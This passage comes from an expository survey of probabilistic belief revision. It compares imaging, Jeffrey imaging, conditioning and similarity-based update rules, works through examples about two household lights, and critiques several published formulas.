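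General imaging constrains the revised distribution very little until the fractions are specified. If every world, including the A-worlds, sends the fraction B(w | A) of its probability to w, the result is conditioning, and if every world sends the fraction B(w), nothing changes. Schwarz uses these deliberately silly choices to show how empty the general formula is, and adds a more serious one, in which the fraction that w′ sends to w is the objective chance, in w′, of w given A. Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026), in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, likewise describe general imaging as a family of rules broad enough to turn any distribution into any other.

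If a house has three lights, there are eight possible worlds. For a sentence that is true in four of them, the user has to specify how to divide the probability of each of the other four worlds among those four, which takes twelve independent numbers. Each new sentence needs its own set. A similarity measure with equal splitting determines all the sets at once, which is a strong practical reason for using one.

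The order of evidence matters too. Suppose the agent images on "the lights are not both on" and then on "the kitchen light is on". After the first step, 01 has probability 0.4, and its nearest world with the kitchen light on is 11. The second step therefore gives 0.4 to both lights being on, which the agent had just learned is false. In the reverse order, the agent ends with 0.7 for 10 and 0.3 for 01, and is no longer certain that the kitchen light is on. Conditioning makes the agent certain of 10 in either order. Eva and Hartmann mention Joyce's objection that imaging is not a genuine response to evidence because it fails to preserve what the agent already knew. The objection is serious if nobody touched the lights between the two reports, but if somebody did, losing the old information may be right.

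### Mixtures of belief states

Gärdenfors proved a theorem that identifies what the general imaging rules have in common. A belief state B is a mixture of B<sub>1</sub> and B<sub>2</sub> if, for some number α between 0 and 1,

B(w) = α × B<sub>1</sub>(w) + (1 − α) × B<sub>2</sub>(w) for every world w.

A rule preserves mixtures if revising a mixture B of B<sub>1</sub> and B<sub>2</sub> always gives a mixture of the revised B<sub>1</sub> and the revised B<sub>2</sub> with the same weights. The theorem is that a rule preserves mixtures if and only if it is general imaging with a transfer function that does not depend on the belief state.

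One direction follows from the formula for general imaging. The prior enters it only as a weight on each fixed fraction, so a mixture of priors leads to the same mixture of posteriors. For the other direction, consider agents who are each certain of a single world. Take the agent who is certain of w′, apply the rule to the sentence A, and let T<sub>A</sub>(w′, w) be the probability that w receives. Any belief state B is a mixture of these extreme states, in which the weight of the one for w′ is B(w′). If the rule preserves mixtures, the revised probability of w must be the sum of B(w′) × T<sub>A</sub>(w′, w), which is the formula for general imaging. (The theorem does not require the fractions to go only to A-worlds. For that, one has to add the success requirement.)

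Conditioning fails the test because the fraction it sends to each world depends on the prior. Ruth's initial probabilities for 11, 10, 01 and 00 were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and Tom's were 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose they now learn that the lights are not both on, and they want to average their opinions with equal weight.

| World | Condition, then average | Average, then condition | Image, then average | Average, then image |
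|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (both on) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 (kitchen only) | 0.583 | 0.600 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| 01 (hall only) | 0.278 | 0.267 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 00 (both off) | 0.139 | 0.133 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The mismatch under conditioning arises because Tom gave the evidence a probability of 0.9 beforehand, while Ruth gave it 0.6. Conditioning their average is the same as averaging their conditioned opinions with weights of 0.6 for Tom and 0.4 for Ruth, so Tom gains influence for having predicted the evidence better. If the two distributions were rival hypotheses about the household instead of two people's opinions, this shift in weight would be ordinary learning from evidence. A rule that preserves mixtures, as imaging does, keeps the weights at one half each, however badly one hypothesis predicted the evidence. This counts heavily against imaging for an agent who wants to find out which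 hypothesis is true.

Leitgeb uses the same feature in *Imaging all the People*. A group that averages its members' opinions and also conditions on evidence gets different answers depending on whether the members condition before or after averaging. People have usually responded by changing how the group combines opinions, or by changing the weights when evidence arrives. Leitgeb instead keeps averaging with fixed weights and replaces conditioning with general imaging.

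His example is a fruit basket that contains an apple and a banana, or only a pear, or only an apple. One person gives these possibilities probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, and the other gives them 1/3 each. They learn that there is no banana in the basket. If they condition and then average, the probability that there is an apple is 7/20, but if they average and then condition, it is 1/3. Suppose instead that they heard the news from someone who would have taken any banana that was there. Taking the banana from the first basket leaves only an apple, so both people should move all the probability of the first possibility to the third. The average probability that there is an apple is then 1/2, whether they average before or after moving the probability. It was also 1/2 before the news, because taking a banana doesn't change whether there is an apple.

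The solution works only if the members use the same transfer function. If Ruth would move all of world 11's probability to 10 and Tom would move all of it to 01, they have no agreed way to image their averaged opinion. Leitgeb thinks people can be expected to share a transfer function when the evidence is about a change in the world and they have the same background knowledge of causes and statistics, as members of a jury might after hearing the same testimony. These cases are fairly limited, and he does not recommend averaging and imaging for every group. But the other half of the theorem implies that anyone who requires a method of learning to agree with averaging for every group and every choice of weights must use general imaging.

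### Imaging on uncertain evidence

Imaging, like conditioning, makes the agent certain of A. Sebastiani defined a version for uncertain evidence in 1998, in work on information retrieval. It copies the form of Jeffrey's rule, and its usual name is Jeffrey imaging. If the new probability of A is x, then

B′(w) = x × B<sup>A</sup>(w) + (1 − x) × B<sup>not A</sup>(w).

The agent images once on A and once on "not A", then averages the two results with weights x and 1 − x. If x is 1, this is ordinary imaging on A.

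Let A be "the lights are not both on". Imaging on A, with equal splitting, gives the probabilities 0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. "Not A" is true only in world 11, so imaging on it moves all the probability there. The table shows the result of raising the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.9 and, in the last column, of leaving it at 0.6.

| World | Prior | Jeffrey's rule, A at 0.9 | Jeffrey imaging, A at 0.9 | Jeffrey imaging, A at 0.6 |
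|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (both on) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 10 (kitchen only) | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| 01 (hall only) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 00 (both off) | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The last column is a problem because the probability of a dark house has fallen from 0.1 to 0.06 even though the agent's opinion about A has not changed. After ten such updates, that probability falls to 0.0006, and the distribution approaches 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.

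Jeffrey's rule cannot do this, because by the law of total probability it returns the prior whenever B(A) stays the same. No such law holds for images. World 00 gains no probability when the agent images on A and loses all it has when the agent images on "not A", so its new probability is 0.6 times the old one. World 10 stays at 0.3 only because the 0.2 it receives from world 11 when the agent images on A happens to make up for the loss.

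### Raising the premises and lowering the conclusion

Eva and Hartmann test rules for uncertain evidence with what they call the validity criterion. When premises logically imply a conclusion, an update that raises or preserves the probability that all the premises are true should not lower the probability of the conclusion. People often argue from premises they are not certain of, and valid arguments would seem to be of little use to them if support for the premises could count against the conclusion. Jeffrey's rule and the Leitgeb–Pettigrew rule both satisfy the criterion.

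Jeffrey imaging violates it even for modus ponens, the argument from "if A, then C" and "A" to "C". In the lights example, the premises are "if the kitchen light is on, the hall light is on" and "the kitchen light is on", and the conclusion is "the hall light is on". World 11 is the only world where both premises are true. In Eva and Hartmann's counterexample, the agent gives worlds 11, 10, 01 and 00 probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.8 and 0.05, so the conclusion starts with a probability of 0.9. The probability that both premises are true then rises from 0.1 to 0.11.

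Imaging on the premises makes the conclusion certain. Imaging on their negation splits world 11's probability equally between 10 and 01, which leaves 01 with 0.85. The new probability of the conclusion is therefore

0.11 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.85 = 0.8665.

The agent has become more confident that both lights are on and less confident that the hall light is on.

Eva and Hartmann prove that no general imaging rule, with or without an equal split, satisfies the criterion when used in this way. Suppose an agent is certain that the hall light is on, gives 11 and 01 probability 0.5 each, and then raises "both lights are on" to 0.6. With an equal split, the image on "not both on" gives 10 a probability of 0.25, and the weighted average gives it 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. The agent now doubts that the hall light is on because of evidence that both lights are on. The only way to prevent this is to send all of 11's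 probability to 01. But for an agent who is certain that the kitchen light is on, all of it must go to 10. A transfer function that does not depend on the agent's beliefs cannot do both.

This suggests letting the fractions depend on those beliefs. Joyce proposed in 2010 dividing a world's probability among its nearest A-worlds in proportion to their prior probabilities. In the modus ponens example, 01 is 16 times as likely as 10, so it receives 16/17 of world 11's probability, and the conclusion's probability rises from 0.9 to 0.906. In the extreme case, 10 has a prior probability of 0, so it receives nothing and the agent remains certain about the hall light.

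Eva and Hartmann showed that Joyce's version never lowers the probability of the conclusion of a modus ponens argument, as long as 10 and 01 are the nearest worlds to 11. They also stated a more general theorem, that Jeffrey imaging with Joyce's fractions satisfies the criterion for any argument that meets one condition. For every world where the premises are true, the conclusion must still be true in at least one of the nearest worlds where the premises are false.

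### A counterexample to the repair

Eva and Hartmann later found, in *The Logic of Partial Supposition* (2021), that Joyce's version fails as well. In terms of the lights, their example gives worlds 11, 10, 01 and 00 probabilities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.08 and 0.22. The probability of "both lights are on" then rises from 0.3 to 0.35. Imaging on the negation of this sentence divides world 11's 0.3 between 10 and 01 in the ratio 0.4 to 0.08, which raises 10 to 0.65. The negation has weight 0.65 in the weighted average, so 10 ends up with a probability of 0.65 × 0.65, or 0.4225. The probability that only the kitchen light is on has therefore risen. The probability of "it is not the case that only the kitchen light is on" has fallen from 0.6 to 0.5775, even though "both lights are on" implies that sentence.

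The conclusion is true at world 01, which is one of the nearest worlds to 11, so the example meets the earlier theorem's condition. The general theorem is therefore false as stated, but the result about modus ponens still holds.

The fault also appears in the running example. "Both lights are on" implies "the lights match", which is true in worlds 11 and 00 and has a prior probability of 0.5. If "both lights are on" rises from 0.4 to 0.42, Jeffrey imaging lowers the probability of "the lights match" to 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.1 = 0.478. Equal splitting and Joyce's fractions give the same result, because world 00 is not among the nearest worlds to 11 and receives none of 11's probability under either.

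By this time Eva and Hartmann were treating imaging as a rule for supposition. Someone who supposes in the indicative mood that a barometer reading is low will expect a storm, but someone who supposes that a miracle or a hand on the needle has made it low will not. Conditioning is the usual model of the first kind of supposition, and imaging is the usual model of the second, which philosophers call subjunctive. A supposition is partial if it only raises the probability of a sentence. Jeffrey's rule covers partial supposition in the indicative mood, and Jeffrey imaging is the obvious candidate for the subjunctive.

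Such a rule would help causal decision theorists evaluate decisions that may not be carried out. If you decide to play football on Sunday, it may still rain, so they need to evaluate the decision under the supposition that the game is likely. Eva and Hartmann think the validity criterion, which they now call monotonicity, applies here too, so deciding to play football should not make it less likely that you will play either football or basketball.

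### Keeping the average or keeping the prior

Zhang (2024), in *On the dilemma for partial subjunctive supposition*, offers a partial defence of Jeffrey imaging based on the defect in the earlier table. Supposing that "both lights are on" has its actual probability of 0.4 already lowers the probability of "the lights match" from 0.5 to 0.46. Raising the supposed probability to 0.42 then raises "the lights match" to 0.478. So the supposition does support its consequences if we compare the result with the 0.46 that the rule gives at the sentence's current probability, rather than with the agent's actual 0.5. Zhang calls this property status quo monotonicity.

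Jeffrey imaging is convex, since a partial supposition gives a weighted average of the two full ones. But it lacks conservativeness, the property of changing nothing when the probability of the supposed sentence stays the same. Zhang proves that Jeffrey's rule is the only rule with both properties. This is because, if the prior is a weighted average of one distribution certain of A and another certain of "not A", the first must be the prior conditioned on A, and the second the prior conditioned on "not A".

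Monotonicity forces any rule that takes a weighted average to agree with Jeffrey's rule. Suppose "both lights are on" stays at 0.4 and none of its consequences may become less probable. Then every set of worlds among 10, 01 and 00 must keep at least its old share of the remaining 0.6. Since the shares of a set and of the rest add up to 1, each must keep exactly its old share, so the image on "not both on" must be the same as conditioning. A monotonic alternative to Jeffrey's rule therefore can't be a simple weighted average, however the fractions are chosen.

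Melissa Fusco had already answered Eva and Hartmann in 2023 by changing the definition of partial imaging. Fusco's version satisfies monotonicity and treats conditioning as a form of imaging, but it violates Gärdenfors's principle that revision should preserve mixtures. Gärdenfors's theorem implies that the fractions in such a rule must depend on the prior. The rule therefore lacks the feature that Leitgeb wanted for groups, though an agent who revises alone may not need it.

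Gebharter and colleagues (2026) say that there is still no generally accepted rule for partial subjunctive supposition, and propose one based on causal models. In their example, a fire has probability 0.005. The alarm sounds in 98% of fires and 15% of the time otherwise, so its probability is about 0.154. Alice supposes subjunctively that the alarm sounds with probability 0.8. The rule removes the causal link from fire to alarm, sets the alarm's probability to 0.8 and recalculates everything that depends on the alarm. The probability of an evacuation rises from 0.16 to 0.786, and the probability of a fire stays at 0.005. Jeffrey's rule gives the same probability for an evacuation but raises the probability of a fire to 0.025.

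This rule is also a weighted average, here of the results of forcing the alarm on and forcing it off, so it also violates monotonicity. The probability of a fire with a silent alarm rises from 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001 to 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.001. "There is no fire without an alarm" follows from "the alarm sounds", yet its probability falls from 0.9999 to 0.999 while the probability that the alarm sounds rises from 0.154 to 0.8.

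In this case the answer seems right. If a faulty timer controlled the alarm and set it off 80% of the time regardless of smoke, a fire would be more likely to go unannounced than it is now. So monotonicity is too strict for at least some subjunctive suppositions, and violating it there counts less against Jeffrey imaging than Eva and Hartmann suggest. The objection still applies when an agent hears evidence about two lights that nobody has touched. That agent has no reason to think any connection between the lights has been cut, so becoming more confident that both are on should not make the agent less confident in "the lights match".

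## Specifying similarity between worlds

Anyone using imaging has to specify which worlds are similar. The two-light example has used Hamming distance so far, which is why the probability of the dark house stayed at 0.1 when the agent imaged on "the lights are not both on".

### Conditions on a distance

The conditions on a distance between worlds mentioned at the start have standard names. If d(w, w′) is the distance between w and w′, they are:

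1. Non-negativity: d(w, w′) ≥ 0.
2. Identity: d(w, w) = 0.
3. Symmetry: d(w, w′) = d(w′, w).
4. Triangle inequality: d(w, w″) ≤ d(w, w′) + d(w′, w″).
5. Faithfulness: if w and w′ are different worlds, d(w, w′) > 0.

Rens, Meyer and Casini (2016), in *Revising Incompletely Specified Convex Probabilistic Belief Bases*, add faithfulness because a measure that puts all worlds at distance zero from each other satisfies the first four conditions. Without faithfulness, an A-world may also be no closer to itself than to another A-world. Imaging on A would then split the first world's probability between the two, although the evidence rules out neither.

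Symmetry is more doubtful. Mishra and Nayak (2016), in *Causal Basis for Probabilistic Belief Change*, assume it but point out that ordinary comparisons are often one-sided. Saying that a non-violent man is like Gandhi means something quite different from saying that Gandhi is like him. Lehmann, Magidor and Schlechta, in *Distance Semantics for Belief Revision*, allow a distance to be an objective count of differences or an agent's own assessment. One of their examples is the probability that the agent would wrongly believe w′ if w were the case. For someone who often overlooks a dim light but never imagines one, this measure would be asymmetric.

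Many different measures satisfy all five conditions. Hamming distance is one, and another puts any two different worlds at distance 1. Under that second measure, 10, 01 and 00 are equally near to 11, so each gains 0.133. A third puts 11 and 00 at distance 1 and every other pair of different worlds at distance 2, which suits the earlier case of a master switch.

### The same house in different words

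Suppose Ruth describes the house using q, "the kitchen light is on", and s, "both lights are in the same state", instead of q and r. She can still express everything she could before (for example, the hall light is on if and only if q and s are both true or both false), but the Hamming distances between some worlds have changed.

When both lights are on, q and s are both true. If only the kitchen light is on, s is false, and if both lights are off, q is false, so each of these worlds differs from "both on" in the truth value of one sentence. If only the hall light is on, q and s are both false, so that world is now the farthest away. Imaging on "the lights are not both on" therefore splits the 0.4 between "kitchen only" and "both off".

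| World | Prior | Basic sentences "kitchen on" and "hall on" | Basic sentences "kitchen on" and "same state" | Basic sentences "hall on" and "same state" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen only | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Hall only | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Both off | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The agent's prior and evidence are the same in all three vocabularies, but the probability of a dark house is 0.1 in one and 0.3 in the other two. Conditioning gives a probability of 0.167 in all three because it doesn't involve comparing worlds.

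Counting disagreements on all three sentences is no more neutral than the other choices, since it amounts to the measure that treats all differences alike. Any two of the four worlds disagree on exactly two of the sentences, so all the surviving worlds tie and gain equal shares.

In *Lost in Translation*, Marquis and Schwind define language independence as robustness to translation of the symbols, and apply the idea to belief revision. They also argue for focusing on restricted types of translation. Hamming distance is robust to some of these. Swapping the names of the two lights, or describing each light as "off" instead of "on", leaves the number of disagreements between any two worlds unchanged, but replacing r with s changes it for some pairs of worlds.

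### Better and worse vocabularies

A defender of Hamming distance can reply that some vocabularies are better than others. *Conditionals and modularity in general logics* (2010) helps to explain why by proving that if two subject matters have separate vocabularies, revising beliefs about both at once by Hamming distance gives the same result as revising each separately.

Suppose an agent is certain that the kitchen and hall lights are both on, then learns that the kitchen light is off. If the basic sentences are "kitchen on" and "hall on", the agent still believes that the hall light is on. If they are "kitchen on" and "same state", the agent still believes that the lights are in the same state, and so concludes that the hall light is off. It is sensible to conclude that the hall light is on if each light has its own switch, and that it is off if one switch controls both.

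A good vocabulary has basic sentences about things that can vary independently. This standard is reasonable, but applying it requires some knowledge of how those things are connected. Hamming distance looks like a purely logical measure only because whoever chose the basic sentences has already judged which things can vary independently.

Delgrande's *Preliminary Considerations on the Modelling of Belief Change Operators by Metric Spaces* uses a general background theory, such as Newtonian mechanics, to fix the distances between worlds in advance. Learning particular facts does not change these distances. A world in which a cat sits one centimetre to the left is close to ours, but one in which the cat can levitate one centimetre above the ground is not, even though counting the basic sentences on which worlds differ might make the two equally distant from ours.

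This works well if the agent is sure of the theory. But if Ruth doesn't know how the house is wired, she is also unsure which worlds are similar. She could include the wiring in her description of each world, but she would then need a distance between worlds that are wired differently.

### Testing a measure against causes

Mishra and Nayak use judgements about causes to test similarity rules. The rule they criticize, from Rens and Meyer's *A New Approach to Probabilistic Belief Change* (2015), gives more of a ruled-out world's probability to the worlds farthest from it. The rationale is that if a world turns out to be impossible, similar worlds should become less credible too. In the running example, 00 is twice as far from the ruled-out world 11 as 10 and 01 are, so it gains 0.2 and they gain 0.1 each. The resulting probabilities are 0.4 for 10, 0.3 for 01 and 0.3 for 00.

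This assumes that similar worlds tend to have similar probabilities, unless there is information to the contrary. Rens and Meyer acknowledge that many distributions aren't like this, and Mishra and Nayak give a simple example. Three coins have the same bias, which is equally likely to be 9 to 1 for heads or 9 to 1 for tails. Three heads and three tails each have a probability of 0.365, although they differ on every coin. Two heads followed by a tail differs from three heads on only one coin, but has a probability of 0.045.

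Mishra and Nayak's main test concerns a child in a factory town who has an asthma attack. The probability of heavy pollution that day was 0.6, and the probability that the child was under stress was 0.05. The probability of an attack is 0.1 with either cause alone, 0.25 with both, and 0.01 with neither. They ask which cause is more likely to be present, given the attack.

| Rule | Pollution | Stress |
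|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Conditioning | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| Farther worlds gain more | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Closer worlds gain more | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Imaging, nearest worlds only | 0.60 | 0.05 |

When more of a ruled-out world's probability goes to farther worlds, stress becomes the likelier cause, even though pollution is equally effective and was twelve times as probable. This happens because the most probable ruled-out world has pollution, no stress and no attack, and the largest share of its probability goes to the surviving world farthest from it, which has stress and no pollution.

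Mishra and Nayak therefore reverse the rule. They define the closeness of two worlds as (d<sub>max</sub> − d) / d<sub>max</sub>, where d is the distance between them and d<sub>max</sub> is the greatest distance between any two worlds. They divide the probability of a ruled-out world, in proportion to closeness, among the remaining worlds whose closeness to it is at least the average for all remaining worlds. In the asthma example, half goes to the nearest world, a quarter to each of the next two, and nothing to the farthest.

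This makes pollution the more likely cause again, but it also lowers the probability of pollution from 0.60 to 0.56, even though an attack is evidence of pollution. Ordinary imaging is no better for diagnosis. The world nearest to one without an attack is the same world with an attack added, so the probabilities of both causes don't change. The example is a good argument against favouring distant worlds, but it is an even better argument for conditioning.

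Mishra and Nayak say that their case rests on a single simple example and that they have not yet identified which properties of Hamming distance make the rule work. Their closeness measure also uses Hamming distance, so it depends on vocabulary in the same way. They use causal judgement to test the answer, but not to determine which worlds are close.

Gebharter and colleagues propose a rule in which a causal model determines how probability moves between worlds. In their example, the model gives an evacuation a probability of 0.98 if a malfunction sets off the fire alarm. Hamming distance counts the differences between worlds and ignores the fact that alarms make people leave, so the nearest world to one with a silent alarm and no evacuation is one where the alarm sounds and everyone stays inside. Imaging by Hamming distance therefore leaves the probability of an evacuation at its prior value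 of 0.16.

The causal rule needs no similarity ordering, but the user has to supply the causal links and the probability of each effect given its causes, which is considerably more than a list of basic sentences. Gebharter and colleagues mention that one could use a causal model to specify a similarity ordering, but they do not pursue this. The rule also gives the probabilities that result from an intervention. In the asthma example, it leaves pollution at 0.60 and stress at 0.05, as ordinary imaging does. This is right if somebody deliberately triggered the attack, but wrong if a doctor wants to know what caused it.

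### Collecting probability from every world

Imaging uses a distance only to find the nearest worlds, and ignores how far away the others are. In *Imagining Probabilistic Belief Change as Imaging*, Rens and Meyer propose a rule that uses all the distances, which they call expected distance imaging. Each surviving world collects some probability from every world, and usually more from those close to it. For each A-world w,

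B′(w) = (1/γ) × Σ<sub>w′</sub> B(w′) × δ(A, w, w′),

and B′(w) = 0 for every other world. Here δ is a weight, and γ is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

General imaging divides each world's probability into fractions that add up to 1. The weights here don't have to add up to 1, so a world's influence depends on both its own probability and how many surviving worlds are near it.

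One of their weights is based on the reciprocal of distance:

δ(A, w, w′) = η / (d(w, w′) + η), where η is a positive number.

Their 2015 paper used 1/d, which is undefined when a world is compared with itself. Adding η to d solves this problem. If η is 1, the weights at distances 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

Suppose an agent is certain that the kitchen light is on, gives world 11 probability 0.3 and world 10 probability 0.7, and then learns that the kitchen light is off. World 01 is at distance 1 from 11 and distance 2 from 10, so its weight is 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.7 × 1/3 = 0.383. The weight of world 00 is 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.45. Dividing each weight by the total, 0.833, gives probability 0.46 for world 01 and 0.54 for world 00.

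So news about the kitchen has raised the probability that the hall light is on from 0.3 to 0.46. Imaging would have left it at 0.3. If the agent had started out certain that both lights were on, the probability for the hall light would have fallen from 1 to 0.6. Changing η doesn't remove this effect, because the new probability in that case is (2 + η) / (3 + 2η), which is always below 2/3. An agent with no reason to connect the two lights therefore becomes much less confident about one when it learns about the other.

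### Retentive and relaxed weights

Rens and Meyer call a weight function retentive if the weight between any two different A-worlds is zero, so that no probability moves from one A-world to another. The weights that reproduce conditioning are retentive, and so are those for imaging if the distance is faithful. A weight function is relaxed if the weight between every A-world and every other world is positive, so that probability moves even between A-worlds. Reciprocal weights are relaxed.

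The difference becomes clear when the agent receives the same evidence again. A second report changes nothing under an inverse-distance rule with retentive weights, but the probabilities keep changing under a relaxed rule. The agent who went from certainty that both lights were on to 0.6 for the hall light would go to 0.533 on hearing a second time that the kitchen light is off, and to 0.511 on hearing it a third time.

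Rens and Meyer simulated this process with eight worlds. They used reciprocal weights and another relaxed function, (d<sub>max</sub> + η − d) / (d<sub>max</sub> + η), each with η = 1 and η = 0.0001, and ran 100 trials for each of the four settings. Each trial started with a random belief state and applied the same random evidence, never a tautology or contradiction, ten times. The average change in a world's probability shrank towards zero. The probabilities usually did not become equal, but they did in the long run when exactly two worlds remained.

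After the first report, each repetition multiplies the probabilities of the surviving worlds by the same matrix of positive weights and rescales them. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the probabilities approach a distribution that depends only on the weights, so the influence of the agent's original opinions about those worlds disappears.

In the running example, repeatedly learning "the lights are not both on" with reciprocal weights and η = 1 moves the probabilities of 10, 01 and 00 towards 0.321, 0.321 and 0.359, whatever their initial values. World 00, where both lights are off, ends up the most probable because it is one step from both 10 and 01, which are two steps from each other.

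The process can be far from complete even when each repetition changes little. With reciprocal weights and η = 0.0001, if two worlds at distance 1 survive, each repetition closes about 0.02% of the gap between their probabilities. Ten repetitions barely change the probabilities, although they would eventually become equal.

Rens and Meyer suggest that retentive weights suit revision, where a repeated report adds no information, and that relaxed weights suit update, where each new observation of a signal confirms it further. But stronger confirmation that the lights are not both on gives the agent no reason to forget which light is more likely to be on. A repeated signal might justify forgetting this if it carried information about the individual lights, but then the agent should use that information instead of relying on a general tendency for probability to spread.

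### Similarity relative to the evidence

Another response to the problem of choosing a measure is that similarity depends on context. Rens and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Belief Revision via Similarity of Worlds*, give the example of a man who resembles a lion in bravery but not in what he eats. They take the evidence to provide the context and replace the weight δ with a similarity function σ<sub>A</sub>(w, w′), which may be different for each sentence A. Their rule, similarity modulo evidence, gives each A-world w the probability

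B′(w) = (1/γ) × Σ<sub>w′</sub> B(w′) × σ<sub>A</sub>(w, w′),

and all other worlds zero. They consider six properties that a similarity function might have:

1. Symmetry: σ<sub>A</sub>(w, w′) = σ<sub>A</sub>(w′, w).
2. Unit boundedness: similarity is between 0 and 1.
3. Identity: σ<sub>A</sub>(w, w) = 1.
4. Multiplicative triangle inequality: σ<sub>A</sub>(w, w″) ≥ σ<sub>A</sub>(w, w′) × σ<sub>A</sub>(w′, w″).
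5. Model preference: an A-world is more similar to any A-world than to any world where A is false.
6. Faithfulness: two different worlds have similarity below 1.

Model preference is the property that makes similarity depend on the learned sentence A, and it can have odd consequences. If A is "the lights are not both on", world 10 has to be more similar to 01 than to 11, because 01 satisfies A and 11 does not. Yet 10 differs from 01 on both lights and from 11 on only one.

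Their main similarity function uses a law that the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987, according to which similarity is e<sup>−distance</sup>. This turns the ordinary triangle inequality into the multiplicative one, since adding distances multiplies similarities. To satisfy model preference as well, they add a penalty:

- σ<sub>A</sub>(w, w′) = e<sup>−d(w, w′)</sup> if w and w′ are the same world or both A-worlds.
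- σ<sub>A</sub>(w, w′) = e<sup>−d(w, w′) − d<sub>max</sub></sup> otherwise.

With a faithful distance, this function has all six properties.

Rens and colleagues give an example in which Quinton knows of three kinds of bird: quails, ravens and swallows. He is certain that his friend Keaton has a quail and a raven, and gives probability 0.5 to Keaton having a swallow too. Keaton's sister then tells Quinton that Keaton has no quails, but that she doesn't know whether he has either of the other birds.

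Four worlds remain. Each world with a raven is at distance 1 from one of the two worlds Quinton had thought possible and distance 2 from the other. Each world without a raven is at distances 2 and 3 from them. The penalty cancels because it is the same in every case. A world with a raven is therefore e (about 2.7) times as probable as one without.

| Keaton has | Shepard-based rule | Equal-split imaging |
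|---|---|---|
| Raven and swallow | 0.365 | 0.5 |
| Raven only | 0.365 | 0.5 |
| Swallow only | 0.135 | 0 |
| None of these birds | 0.135 | 0 |

Rens and colleagues point out that worlds with a raven remain more than twice as likely as those without. But Quinton had been certain about the raven, and hearing from someone who knew nothing about ravens has left him only 73% sure. The loss grows with the number of things he was certain of. If he had been certain about ten other kinds of bird, he would now be only 73% sure of each, and the probability that he was right about all ten would fall to 0.731<sup>10</sup>, or about 4%.

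The rule also changes beliefs when the agent learns nothing at all. Suppose the agent in the house with two lights hears that the kitchen light is either on or off. Every world survives, so the weights are 1, 0.368 and 0.135 at distances 0, 1 and 2. World 11 collects

0.4 + 0.3 × 0.368 + 0.2 × 0.368 + 0.1 × 0.135 = 0.597.

The total for all four worlds is 1.871, so the probability of world 11 falls from 0.4 to 0.319. The others go from 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.273, 0.227 and 0.181. After hearing this tautology ten times, the agent would give each world a probability of almost exactly 0.25.

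This is a serious fault in a rule for learning facts, and reciprocal weights have it too. Rens and colleagues call the spread of probability away from old beliefs arguably undesirable, and then combine the rule with conditioning. The table shows what each rule does with the original evidence, "the lights are not both on".

| World | Prior | Conditioning | Equal-split imaging | Reciprocal weights, η = 1 | Shepard-based rule |
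|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (both on) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 (kitchen only) | 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.374 | 0.395 |
| 01 (hall only) | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.306 |
| 00 (both off) | 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.100 | 0.293 | 0.300 |

Both weighted rules roughly triple the probability of a dark house. Most of the increase comes from worlds 10 and 01, which the evidence did not rule out.

Making similarity depend on the evidence doesn't stop it from depending on vocabulary either. The evidence determines which pairs of worlds receive the penalty, but the distances still come from counting basic sentences. If the basic sentences are "kitchen on" and "same state", the Shepard-based rule gives the dark house a probability of 0.235 instead of 0.300.

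### A missing division

Rens and colleagues also say that their framework includes earlier rules as special cases. This is true of conditioning, which results if each world has similarity 1 to itself and 0 to every other, as long as the evidence has positive probability. For equal-split imaging, they give a function that is 1 if w is one of the A-worlds nearest to w′, and 0 otherwise. As printed, this function gives the wrong result when two or more A-worlds tie for nearest to w′.

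Suppose an agent gives worlds 11 and 10 probability 0.5 each and learns that the lights are not both on. Equal-split imaging divides world 11's probability between 10 and 01, so 10 ends up with 3/4 and 01 with 1/4. The printed function counts world 11's probability twice because 11 has two nearest neighbours. It adds the full 0.5 to both 10 and 01, giving them 1 and 0.5. Dividing by the total of 1.5 makes the new probabilities 2/3 and 1/3.

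In the running example, the same mistake gives worlds 10, 01 and 00 the probabilities 0.5, 0.429 and 0.071 instead of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The dark house loses probability even though the evidence is compatible with it, which never happens under imaging.

Dividing by the number of nearest worlds fixes the problem, because world 11 then has weight 1/2 with each of its neighbours. Rens and Meyer's weights for expected distance imaging include this division and give the correct result. The general formula can therefore reproduce equal-split imaging, but not with the printed similarity function.

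Rens and colleagues also give a symmetric version of the function. It violates the multiplicative triangle inequality, although they say it satisfies it. World 11 has similarity 1 to both 10 and 01, so the inequality requires 10 and 01 to have similarity 1 to each other, but their similarity under the function is 0. The inequality still fails if the division is restored, because 0 is less than 1/2 × 1/2.

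## Learning a fact or learning of a change

In the asthma example, imaging gave the right probabilities if somebody had triggered the attack, and conditioning gave the right ones for a doctor looking for the cause. So the choice between the rules seems to depend on how the evidence came to be true. Computer scientists found the same distinction in databases, where a new record may correct a mistake about an employee's salary or report a new raise.

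Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992) gave this contrast between revision and update its standard form in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*. They argue that no single set of postulates suits both.

### A book and a magazine

Philippa looks into a badly lit room with a book and a magazine in it. She knows that one is on the table and the other is on the floor, and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. Eva and colleagues use a version of this case in *Four Approaches to Supposition* and trace it to Matthew Ginsberg and Pavlos Peppas.

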